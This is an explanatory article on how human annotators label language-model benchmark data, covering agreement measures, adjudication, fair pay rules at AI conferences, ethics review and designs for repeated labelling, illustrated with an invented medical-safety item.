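# Annotator agreement and fair pay in labelling data for language-model evaluation

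## Who labels evaluation data and why agreement and pay matter

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, consisting of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the output. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and organisations consult the scores when choosing a model to buy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls such automated tests "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and says good evaluation practice can inform decisions including procurement.

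Such a score usually depends on human judgement. A person wrote the question, decided which answer was right, or read the model's output and marked it. The people who do this work are called annotators, and each thing they work on (a question, a model's answer, a pair of answers) is called an item. For any benchmark that depends on annotators, readers need to know whether they can trust the labels and whether the organisers treated the annotators fairly. These questions are connected because the terms on which people work affect the labels they give.

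### What people do for a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems briefly, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact-match scoring is only as accurate as the key, so the human work has moved to an earlier stage. Benchmark authors wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks. Language models generated items for 31.2%, and the paper recommends particular care in verifying these items.

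Writing questions is the most visible job. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gathered 2,500 questions with known answers from specialists in dozens of subjects, and rejected any that the leading models of the time could already solve. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on each question, organisers and expert reviewers decided whether to accept it, and the public could report errors after release. Checking can take much of a project's labour. For *GDPval* (2025), a test that OpenAI built from the everyday work of 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put every task through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

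Other annotators judge a model's outputs. They may rate each output separately, giving it a category such as "safe" or a point on a scale. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a study in which four people scored an interactive character's replies from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent). Annotators may instead compare outputs. The GDPval graders saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The organisers had removed the models' names from the files, but style could still reveal which model had produced the work, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

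Finally, someone may write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Much of the judgement then happens before any model has answered. The rubric instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a clinical benchmark, require criteria that a grader can answer yes or no. A criterion should also give the actual value, for instance that the answer "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", rather than only asking whether the answer mentions creatinine. A language model drafts the criteria in that benchmark, so people do not always do this job.

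*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from the main venues in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of the annotation tasks it found for 2022–2025, 33.2% involved picking from fixed categories, 29.0% rating on a scale, 13.8% making comparisons, and 10.5% writing or rewriting text.

### One item, from question to reference label

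An invented example shows how the jobs fit together. A hospital doctor writes a question in the voice of a 67-year-old patient who has moderate chronic kidney disease and takes lisinopril for his blood pressure. The patient asks whether he may take ibuprofen for knee pain. The doctor also writes a reference answer, which advises him to try paracetamol and avoid ibuprofen because it can damage his kidneys further, especially when taken with lisinopril. A colleague checks the facts and approves the item. The organisers then put the question to a language model, which recommends paracetamol but adds that two or three days of ibuprofen would be fine if the pain persists.

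Two doctors separately judge whether that answer is safe, using the same written instructions. A family doctor reads it in two minutes and marks it safe because it puts paracetamol first and the course of ibuprofen is short. A kidney specialist spends ten minutes on it, looks up the combination of drugs and marks it unsafe. Both took reasonable care, but the instructions didn't cover short courses, so each relied on experience.

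The project needs a single label, so the organisers have to settle the disagreement, a step known as adjudication. They could ask the two doctors to talk it over, but here they give the item to a senior physician, who reads both justifications and decides on "unsafe" because the answer didn't include advice to consult anyone first. "Unsafe" becomes the item's reference label, or gold label, which the dataset treats as correct, and the model loses a point. The organisers also add a line about short courses to the instructions. If they later want to use a model grader, meaning a language model that judges outputs in place of a person, they will test whether it also marks this answer unsafe.

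Real projects do this on a far larger scale. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians judged the same model answers against rubrics. The finished dataset may not preserve the family doctor's "safe". Someone who downloads it could see only one label, with no way of knowing that a competent doctor had read the same answer and reached the opposite conclusion.

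### Who the annotators are

Both annotators in the example are domain experts, meaning they have professional or academic knowledge of the subject. For GDPval, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years of work in the occupation, and the average was 14. Crowdworkers, by contrast, find short tasks through an online platform and usually have no specialist qualification, but how they are selected and trained varies. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an account of a project that hired 14 people through Upwork, screened them with sample questions, trained them, and had three of them label each of 15,000 online comments for abuse.

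Students and paper authors also do a great deal of labelling. Twelve people, from professors to master's students, labelled the audit's hand-checked sample, and some of them were co-authors. Authors know their own categories best, which helps with hard cases. But two authors may agree because they have spent months discussing the categories, and strangers with only the written instructions might not agree.

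The right group of annotators depends on the task. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) concludes that legal texts often need experts, who can resolve ambiguities that others would misread. For simpler work, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the pooled labels of several non-experts can be highly reliable.

The mix has changed a good deal within a few years. Kunilovskaya and colleagues sorted annotation tasks by where the annotators came from:

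| Source of annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Another specified group (students, experts, hired assistants, colleagues) | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| The paper's own authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| A mixture of groups | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Not stated | 13.1% | 8.3% |

The number of crowdsourced tasks rose from 358 to 476, but the other kinds grew much faster. The group that grew most includes both hired students and heart surgeons, so these figures do not show a simple move from crowdworkers to professionals. The share of tasks whose annotators had specialised knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%, while the share requiring no special knowledge fell from 58.5% to 32.2%. A plausible explanation is that researchers are setting harder tasks and looking for people who can do them, although the audit did not test this.

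The numbers are uncertain because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching for keywords about annotation and used a language model to extract the details. The source of the annotators was one of the harder details to identify. Two people who read the same papers agreed on it for only 66.2% of tasks, and the model matched the final human label for 59.4%. Still, errors that were equally common in both periods would tend to make a change like this one look smaller, and would not easily produce a fall of nearly half.

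### Agreement as evidence

Those last percentages measure inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which annotators working independently give the same items the same labels. If the family doctor and the kidney specialist both judged the same 100 answers and gave the same verdict on 85, the simplest measure of their agreement would be 85%.

Researchers measure whether two doctors agree because they usually cannot check directly whether either is right. If a biopsy later settles a diagnosis, they can compare each doctor's answer with the result instead, but most labels have no such independent check. Only medical judgement can determine whether the advice about ibuprofen was acceptable, and the annotators supply that judgement.

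The instructions are supposed to fix a correct label for every item, but researchers have no independent list of correct labels to check the annotators against. Artstein describes the usual solution, which is to test whether the labelling process gives consistent results. Different people label the same items, because one person might remember their earlier answers. If the results are consistent, the process is reliable; otherwise, nobody has good grounds to expect the labels to be correct. Researchers generally run this test on a sample, revise the instructions where annotators disagreed, and test again. Once the process proves reliable, a single annotator can label the rest.

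The inference holds only if the annotators work from written instructions and do not confer. If the two doctors had discussed the ibuprofen case, researchers would learn very little about the instructions from their matching verdict. The sample must also resemble the rest of the material, and the annotators should come from a clearly defined population, so that researchers know what assumptions the annotators shared before they read the guidelines.

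Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling would give the same labels, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by a tenth of a degree with an infrared one whose readings vary by four tenths. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if it was badly calibrated it will consistently give the wrong temperature. When annotators agree on a wrong label, the cause is usually a shared assumption. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two observers may hold the same prejudice and both be wrong. Two family doctors who had both learned that a few days of ibuprofen never hurts would have agreed on "safe", and the item would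 have gone into the dataset without adjudication.

It matters who the annotators are, and high agreement does not show that a project chose the right ones. Artstein cites a study in which people judged how likely a diagnosis was from cautious phrases in medical notes, such as "could represent pneumonia". Those with medical training consistently read the phrases as expressing a greater likelihood than those without. The members of each group could have agreed perfectly with one another, yet one group was probably closer to what the notes' writers meant. Hiring only specialists also carries a risk, James warns, because a homogeneous group of experts may agree strongly and amplify a bias they all share.

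High agreement can also be weak evidence that annotators can tell the labels apart, if nearly every item gets the same label. Artstein imagines two psychiatrists who assess 1,000 patients. Each diagnoses five as paranoid, and no patient appears on both lists. They agree on 990 patients, or 99%, because nearly all the patients are healthy and both psychiatrists call them normal. There is still no evidence that either psychiatrist can recognise paranoia.

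Low agreement is also ambiguous. It may come from careless work or vague instructions, but some items have more than one valid answer. When experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation for GDPval, they agreed 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be error, but some is surely because good professionals want different things from a report or a slide deck, and rewriting the instructions would not change that.

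### Why pay belongs with the labels

Payment affects how long annotators spend on each item, and therefore what they notice. James reviews the research on this. Many projects pay a flat sum per item, although some items take far longer than others, so slow or careful annotators can earn very little per hour and everyone has a reason to hurry. Tight deadlines also push people towards superficial judgements, which James warns may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, two tired doctors who mark an answer safe whenever they notice nothing alarming will agree most of the time, so someone who looked only at the agreement figure might think the rushed project was the better one.

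Fair treatment would matter even if it made no difference to the data. A project could publish excellent labels without having paid its annotators for training or time spent on corrections, and measures of agreement wouldn't show this. Ethical work that James cites also covers whether annotators have any say in how they work and whether the project is open with them. Fair treatment and data quality are still connected, sometimes in a single item. Under a flat fee, the family doctor who spent two minutes on the ibuprofen answer would have earned five times as much per hour as the kidney specialist who looked up the drugs, even though the specialist's label became the final one.

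## What conference rules and ethics guidelines require

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and each conference sets its own conditions for accepting papers. For an academic benchmark, these conditions are often the most specific rules on annotators that anyone outside the project will check. They apply only to people who submit papers, so a company that keeps a benchmark for its own use or posts it on its own website does not have to follow them, although employment law still applies to it.

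The rules also differ in how binding they are. Some are conditions of publication, and authors who break them can have their paper rejected. Others require authors to report something or explain why they haven't, and the rest are advice.

### Conditions of publication

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has the clearest rule on pay. Its Code of Ethics requires that all research participants receive appropriate compensation, and that researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract work respect the "minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is carried out". NeurIPS adopted the code in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

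The Code does not define "appropriate", so only crowdsourced and contract work has a minimum pay rate that anyone could check. It also does not specify how to count the hours. Suppose a project pays doctors $2 for each answer they judge, where the minimum wage is $15 an hour. A doctor who takes two minutes per answer earns $60 an hour, and one who takes ten minutes earns $12. If each judges one answer, together they earn $4 for twelve minutes' work, or $20 an hour, so the project complies on average but underpays the slower doctor.

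The handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) allows the organisers to refuse a paper that violates the Code and to investigate at any time, even after publication. They may also revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions. Ordinarily, a reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviewers, flags a paper and an ethics committee comments on it. The committee cannot reject the paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is. These procedures depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a reviewer usually knows only what the authors report about annotators' pay.

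Benchmark papers go to a separate Evaluations and Datasets Track, which follows the main conference on conduct and ethics review, according to the call for papers from NeurIPS (2026). Its reviewers have a list of mandatory checks for each type of paper. For studies centred on people, such as user studies or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) require documents from an ethics board or its equivalent and confirmation that all participants received fair compensation. The lists for new datasets and new benchmarks include neither check. If a kidney specialist tries out a medical chatbot in a user study, the reviewer must therefore check for confirmation that she was fairly paid. If she labels the same chatbot's answers for a new benchmark, the Code still protects her, but the reviewer's list does not include a check on her pay.

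ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has no wage rule of its own. ICML's *Research Ethics* describes its guidelines as an adaptation of the NeurIPS Code and refers readers to the Code for a fuller discussion. It is unclear whether this makes the Code's wage floor binding on ICML authors, though it reads more like a reference than a rule. ICML expects researchers who work with human subjects to show that they followed their home institution's ethics procedure or qualified for an exemption. The author instructions from ICML (2026) contain no questions about annotators or their pay.

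### Disclose or justify

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Authors complete ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* when they submit. Its section D, for papers that used annotators or other human participants, has five questions:

- **D1:** Did the authors report the full instructions, including any warnings about risks?
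- **D2:** Did they report how they recruited and paid people, and discuss whether the pay was adequate given, for example, the country where those people live?
- **D3:** Did they discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use?
- **D4:** Did an ethics board approve the data collection or find it exempt?
- **D5:** Did they report the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics?

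D2 requires the most work. Under the guidance, authors should report the amount paid for each task, including bonuses, and explain how they estimated the time a task would take, how they set the wage and how they determined that it was fair. For the ibuprofen item, a good answer might report a fee of $12 per judgement and a pilot in which doctors took a median of six minutes. That makes $120 an hour, which the authors would then compare with, say, the local minimum wage or what a hospital pays those doctors. ACL Rolling Review doesn't specify which comparison to use, so either answer would be equally complete, but comparing a doctor's fee with the minimum wage is a much weaker argument that the fee is fair.

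ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects submissions over the checklist, meaning that it turns them away without a full review, only if they "systematically fail" to provide either the relevant sections or a justification for the questions that apply to them. A "no" with a proper justification is not grounds for rejection. For example, authors could write that they cannot report hourly pay because the platform did not record working time. Reviewers use the checklist as one factor in their judgement, so a poor justification may still count against a paper. But the questions are about transparency, and the checklist contains no minimum rate, so authors who disclose a low wage and defend it badly have still completed it.

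NeurIPS (2026) includes a similar checklist in its paper template, and papers submitted without it are desk-rejected. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Question 14 covers instructions, screenshots and "details about compensation (if any)", and question 15 covers risks to participants and ethics approval. Under question 13, on new datasets, the paper should also discuss consent. None of these questions covers how the authors set the wage or why they think it fair.

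Question 9 differs in asking whether the research conforms to the Code of Ethics "in every respect". Authors who answer "no" must explain the special circumstances that required a deviation. The checklist thus allows a justified "no", even though violating the Code can get a paper rejected. NeurIPS does not say what happens to authors who admit to having paid below the floor. A shortage of funds seems a weak justification, since a project can label fewer items instead.

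NeurIPS and ICML used to request more exact figures. An earlier NeurIPS checklist and the ICML (2024) paper guidelines both asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants. Readers can compare an hourly wage with a legal minimum or a professional salary. "Details about compensation" may be only a fee per item, which readers can't convert to hourly pay without knowing how long the item took.

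Disclosing these details also has a scientific purpose. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021) counts compensation, along with the interface and the training examples, among the choices researchers make when they design a task, and warns that these choices become sources of variability if authors don't report them properly. If a paper doesn't report pay, someone who repeats its labelling project at half the rate may get different labels and not know why.

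On its guidance page *Authors*, the ACL's ethics committee tells researchers to report annotators' expertise or education, their training and any risk in the task. This fills one gap in the checklist, because D1 to D5 do not explicitly cover professional qualifications, which may be what readers of a medical benchmark most need to know about the annotators. The page does not mention pay.

### Which country's minimum wage

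Researchers can easily hire annotators in other countries, where the minimum wage may be different. The NeurIPS Code applies the minimum wage of the place where the work is done. The checklist in the NeurIPS template cites the Code but words the rule differently, requiring at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". In separate guidance for the checklist, NeurIPS uses the phrase "in your country", which plainly means the authors' country. "Data collector" could mean the researcher or the annotator who collects the data, and only the second reading would match the Code. Since both documents are presented as restating the Code, its own text should presumably prevail, but authors who read only the checklist would not know there was a conflict.

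Recommendations from outside the conferences also differ. In *Responsible Research with Crowds*, Silberman and colleagues (2018) propose that clients, meaning whoever commissions the work, pay the minimum wage of their own location. They worry that clients who forget the people behind a platform may unintentionally underpay them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, recommends a living wage for the place where the annotator lives. This is an estimate of what a decent standard of living costs there, and it is usually higher than the legal minimum. Fairwork, a research project that rates companies on working conditions, sets the local minimum wage as the first requirement on pay in its AI Principles and a local living wage as the second. All three recommendations are advisory, and a conference will not reject a paper for ignoring them.

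Suppose one country has a minimum wage of $12 an hour and a living wage of $18, and another has a minimum of $2 and a living wage of $4. The floors then come out as follows:

| Standard | Client in the richer country, annotator in the poorer | Client in the poorer country, annotator in the richer |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code: minimum wage where the work is done | $2 | $12 |
| NeurIPS checklist guidance: minimum wage in the authors' country | $12 | $2 |
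| Silberman and colleagues: minimum wage at the client's location | $12 | $2 |
| Partnership on AI: local living wage | $4 | $18 |
| Fairwork: local minimum, then local living wage | $2, then $4 | $12, then $18 |

If pay is set by the client's location, the client saves nothing by hiring where wages are low. This rule is also easy to apply, because the client needs only one figure, wherever the annotators live. But when the client is in the poorer country, which is less common, the rule can permit paying $2 an hour to someone who lives where the legal minimum is $12. Paying the annotator's local minimum wage avoids that result, but that wage may be too low to live on, and some countries, such as Sweden, have no statutory minimum. A local living wage comes closest to what annotators need, but the client has to find a credible estimate for every place they work.

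A client can satisfy every row by paying the higher of the minimum wage in the client's country and the living wage where the annotator lives. In the example, that is $12 in one direction and $18 in the other.

These pay minimums do little for specialists. A project could meet all of them by paying a kidney specialist $18 an hour, although hardly any specialist in the richer country would accept that. D2 is the only conference rule that gives a reviewer grounds to object to such a wage, because it requires authors to argue that the wage was fair.

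### When an ethics board has to approve the work

Universities commonly require an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, to review research on people before it begins. The hard part is deciding whether annotators are being studied or simply doing a job.

Under the US federal regulations known as the Common Rule, whether a study involves human subjects depends largely on whom the information is about. A human subject is, roughly, a living person about whom a researcher obtains and studies information, for instance by interacting with that person. A doctor who marks the ibuprofen answer "unsafe" gives the researchers information about the answer, so on that reading the doctor is a worker and the board has no human subject to protect. But if the researchers use the same labels to find out whether family doctors are more lenient than kidney specialists,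 the study is about doctors.

Benchmark projects can cross this line after they begin, because researchers often decide what to analyse after they have collected the labels. Institutions also disagree about where the line is. Some treat all crowdwork for machine learning as human-subjects research, while others hold that crowdworkers are rarely subjects. Psychology settled on common requirements for such work earlier. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined how far comparable norms had developed at NeurIPS, ICLR (another major machine-learning conference) and the publisher Springer.

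The Common Rule was not written with online platforms in mind, even at its last revision, which leaves a gap. Someone who spends a week labelling violent threats runs the same risk of distress whether or not a board considers them a research subject. If they count as a worker rather than a subject, the board may never review the task, and if they are also a freelancer on a platform, they may have no employer with a duty to look after them.

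Researchers can close the gap by assessing the risks whatever the board decides, using the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics on which the Common Rule rests. Respect for persons would mean telling annotators beforehand what they will read and letting them stop. Beneficence would mean limiting their exposure to distressing material. Justice would mean asking whether the worst tasks go to people who can least afford to refuse them. A board can also address employment conditions itself. Earlham, an American college, tells researchers that paid online participants are workers whom they must treat fairly as temporary contractors, even in studies that qualify as exempt.

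Conferences mostly defer to the authors' institution on ethics review. NeurIPS requires authors to follow their institution's procedures if researchers or a technical system interact directly with participants. That could cover a doctor who questions a chatbot to test it. Authors whose institution has no formal process, as at many small companies, can use an informal equivalent, such as a review by their peers. For checklist question D4, ACL Rolling Review accepts either an approval or a finding that the work was exempt. A board must make that finding, so authors cannot claim an exemption without having asked for one.

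FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, warns authors that approval from an ethics board may be necessary in some cases but may not be sufficient by itself. For example, a board might approve the consent form for a labelling task without asking whether the hourly rate was fair.

### What the rules ask about agreement

Authors can answer D1 to D5 in full without having measured agreement. Neither these five questions nor the NeurIPS Code names an agreement coefficient or sets a threshold. Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should report error bars and the sources of variation behind them, but the examples given are sources such as random starting points and the split between training and test data, not disagreement between annotators. A benchmark with an answer key from a single doctor could therefore satisfy every question, provided the authors described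 the doctor's instructions and pay.

Agreement does appear in the documents that accompany a dataset. For its Evaluations and Datasets Track, NeurIPS requires a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of a dataset's contents and structure. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now also include "Responsible AI" fields on matters such as limitations and bias. One field records how people made the dataset. According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines (2026), it should cover the labelling scheme, the annotators' instructions, quality control and "inter-annotator agreement scores where available".

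Authors have to give some account of the annotation, because failing to fill in the required fields may be grounds for rejection. Agreement scores are a weaker obligation because they are required only "where available". Authors who measured agreement should report it even if the result was poor, but they break no rule if they never measured it. NeurIPS does not specify a coefficient, a minimum score or a number of annotators. A single threshold for every dataset would be hard to defend, since how much agreement is reasonable to expect depends on the task.

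Authors must also complete a validity field, stating what real-world concept the data should measure and giving evidence that it does. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the file, suggests expert validation of the labels or an independent audit as evidence. For crowdsourced work, it also requests the platform, the criteria for screening annotators and the compensation arrangements. The dataset's permanent record can therefore include pay, but again there is no standard for judging it.

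The Croissant format can record more than NeurIPS requires. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), published by MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium that maintains Croissant, has a field for the number of human labels per item. Another field covers how the annotators' raw judgements became the final labels, including disagreement on individual items and systematic differences between social groups. The ibuprofen project could use this second field to record that a family doctor had called the answer safe before a senior physician overruled him. The specification doesn't name an agreement coefficient, and neither field is on the NeurIPS list of minimum metadata.

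ACL Rolling Review suggests other templates, including datasheets and data statements, which are structured descriptions of a dataset and the people behind it. It links data statements to D5, which covers annotators' backgrounds. It offers the templates to help with documentation but doesn't instruct projects to report agreement in them. Whichever template it uses, a project needs to decide how many labels to collect per item before recruiting annotators, because measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same item.

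## Recruiting annotators and planning repeated labels

The organisers of the ibuprofen project need to know who their annotators will be before deciding how many should label each item. One kidney specialist may cost as much as several crowdworkers, so they should first ask whether a careful person without medical training could do the job.

### Deciding whether a task needs experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provides the classic evidence for using cheaper annotators. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small online tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten labels per item. In one task, annotators rated the emotions in 100 news headlines. One expert did better than one crowdworker, but the average of four crowdworkers typically matched an expert. Matching an expert took two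 crowdworkers for anger and nine for surprise, while ten were not enough for fear. In another task, on the meaning of "president", the crowd's majority label differed from the answer key on one of 177 examples, and the key was wrong.

All five tasks relied on ordinary knowledge of English. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary from person to person, but it cannot supply knowledge the group lacks. If most crowdworkers don't know that ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril, hiring more of them will make the wrong verdict more consistent.

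Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared how different groups labelled specialist texts from political science. Five experts labelled texts on their own subject, either climate security or fiscal policy, with 20 texts for each. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, and a group of crowdworkers labelled the same texts with the same instructions. Thirteen language models largely agreed on half of the texts and were divided on the other half. The table shows how often members of each group gave the same yes-or-no label.

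| Annotators | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

On the easier texts, the students also matched the experts 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the crowdworkers. On the harder texts, the experts disagreed with each other as much as the students did, so their extra knowledge did not resolve the ambiguity. The comparison is small, and the students were doctoral students in political science, not laypeople. But it suggests that a project may not need the most specialised annotators if the difficulty comes from the wording of the instructions.

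Agreement among cheaper, non-expert annotators doesn't show that they can replace experts. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 language students label opinions and feelings in TED talks, with two students per talk, and compared their labels with an experienced linguist's. On entertainment talks, the students agreed with each other relatively well about which sentences were evaluative, but their agreement with the linguist was among the lowest for any subject. A team that is unsure whom to hire should therefore have a few experts and a few non-experts label the same trial items. Experts also disagree, so the non-experts need only agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used this standard, with three experts who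 each made 1,050 judgements.

### Checking expertise

The first thing to check is an annotator's credentials. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), at least one licensed accountant completed or reviewed every audit document in the answer key. Credentials also need to match the items, since a dermatologist is a qualified doctor but may know little about kidney drugs. Finding the right people can be slow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) recruited 45 scientists qualified to assess particular papers, in three stages between September 2025 and April 2026.

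Crowdwork platforms offer other filters. Snow and colleagues describe two on Mechanical Turk: a minimum score on a short test and a minimum share of earlier work that clients accepted. The acceptance rate is weaker evidence of good work, because clients may accept poor work without checking it.

The best way to check candidates is a paid trial on items like the real ones. Candidates for the ibuprofen project might judge 20 answers, including a few that sound reassuring but are dangerous, and give a reason for each verdict. The organisers should score candidates only on items whose correct label is beyond serious dispute. If they reject people over debatable items, they will end up with annotators who share their opinions.

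### Writing and piloting the instructions

Better instructions can greatly improve agreement. In one of their tasks, Nakamura and colleagues labelled whether texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics, using instructions based only on a published paper's description. Their agreement was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement rose to 0.64 when they labelled the texts again.

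Some of that gain may come from memory, because the same people labelled the same texts twice. Memory is unlikely to explain all of it, since most of the recent language models also agreed more with the humans under the new instructions. The new rules may also suit those 100 texts better than they would suit others.

Piloting the instructions on a small batch can reveal gaps before they affect the whole dataset. Imamovic and colleagues found several gaps only when they analysed the finished labels. Their guidelines did not specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. In one long sentence, one student labelled only the first clause, in which biologists were "furious", and the other labelled only the second.

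For the ibuprofen project, a pilot might consist of 30 answers that every doctor labels alone. The organisers then discuss the disagreements with the doctors. If a doctor misread a dose, the instructions need no change. If the doctors made different assumptions about short courses, a new rule will help. If they hold different but defensible medical views, a rule may only hide the dispute. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into one category can raise agreement but reduce validity. The rule "When in doubt, mark unsafe" would have this effect, because the doctors would agree more often but penalise some good answers.

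Going through shared items together in this way is called calibration. The annotators for *QUEST* (2026), who audited training data for AI research agents, calibrated on a small shared set before they started. Their agreement then exceeded 95% on every criterion. But annotators who calibrate may develop conventions that never reach the written instructions, which is why Nakamura and colleagues skipped it. A project that calibrates should write down every decision so that someone who missed the meeting could apply it.

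The pilot also shows how long items take, which the organisers need to know to set pay. It can also help them choose the number of labels per item. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests models' creativity through drawing, used a pilot on 30 drawings to estimate how closely raters agreed, and chose 12 ratings per drawing for each question.

### Keeping the agreement test independent

Once the revisions are finished, the organisers should freeze the instructions and measure agreement on new items, because the doctors have already discussed the pilot items and the organisers wrote the rules with those cases in mind. If the rules change again during the test, the result will mix labels made under two sets of instructions and won't show how well the doctors agree under either set.

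The doctors must not confer during the test or see a suggested label from a model, because either could bias their labels in the same direction. They can discuss disagreements afterwards, but the organisers should save the original labels first and calculate agreement from those.

Agreement measured after discussion says little about how consistently people label, because any two annotators who settle every disagreement will reach 100%, even if they began far apart. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) sorted survey answers by theme and reached 0.65 on an agreement coefficient when working separately, then 100% after resolving their conflicts. They reported both figures, so readers can see where they started. The two annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also worked separately, on about 8,800 small units, and then resolved every difference, giving "agreement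 of 1.0". Their discussion produced labels for improving the project's prompts, but the 1.0 is not evidence that another pair would have chosen the same labels.

Partial reconciliation causes the same problem less visibly. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project in which experts' agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they reconciled their labels. The higher figure measures agreement among people who had just compared answers. Even the lower figure probably does not represent the whole dataset, because the organisers had picked items on which language models disputed the original label.

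Experts can appear more or less consistent than crowdworkers depending on which round of expert ratings a paper reports. For SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports agreement of 0.492 for crowdworkers, 0.413 for experts in their first round and 0.7127 for experts in their second.

*FinancialAuditBench* sensibly reports no agreement figure, because the auditors developed much of their feedback together and a figure calculated afterwards would have been misleading. But auditors spent over 1,100 hours on the project, and two of them could have used some of that time to complete the same few documents separately before anyone conferred.

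### Sharing out the labels

The simplest way to get repeated labels is to have every annotator label every item. In DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. This makes it easy to compare any two raters and to spot one who is unusually strict, but few projects could pay specialists to do it.

Most projects assign each item to several annotators from a larger pool. The organisers should record an anonymous identifier for each annotator, because without one nobody can later tell whether a low score reflects a bad answer or a strict annotator. They should also vary which annotators work together, because the shared habits of a fixed group will affect a whole batch.

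Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated two models to estimate how many human labels a test needs to tell them apart. One model matched the human raters, and the other had 30% of its responses randomly altered. On a dataset of toxic comments, 500 labels were enough to compare the models by accuracy when the simulation ignored which raters had worked together, but 2,500 were needed when it kept the original batches, each with the same people rating 20 comments.

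The cheapest way to label a dataset and still measure agreement is to label most items once and a random subsample twice. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts independently reviewed 25 of 626 records of AI agents at work and agreed on 92.6% of labels. Ideally, annotators shouldn't know which items will get a second label, since they may take more care over those.

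Suppose the ibuprofen project can afford 600 expert labels, and any two of its doctors would agree on 85% of items. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 70%, assuming the labels are correct.

| Use of the 600 labels | Disagreements found | Disagreements hidden | Margin on the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 items once | 0 | about 90 | ±3.7 points |
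| 300 items twice | about 45 | 0 | ±5.2 points |
| 500 items, 100 of them twice | about 15 | about 60 | ±4.0 points |

Labelling 600 items once gives the most precise score, but the organisers could not report agreement and would not know that a second doctor would have disputed 90 of the labels.

With 300 items labelled twice, they can identify every disputed item and send it to a senior physician, although those 45 extra opinions would need their own budget. They would also know the agreement rate to within about four percentage points. But the benchmark would cover half as many items, so it might omit whole groups of drugs.

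The mixed design measures how reliable the labelling process is, to within about seven points, and loses little precision in the model's score. It can't identify which of the 400 items with a single label are doubtful. The mixed design is probably the best choice if the pilot went well and readers will use only the overall score. If each label has to be reliable on its own, for instance because the project will publish the items as examples of safe advice, double labelling is worth the loss of coverage.

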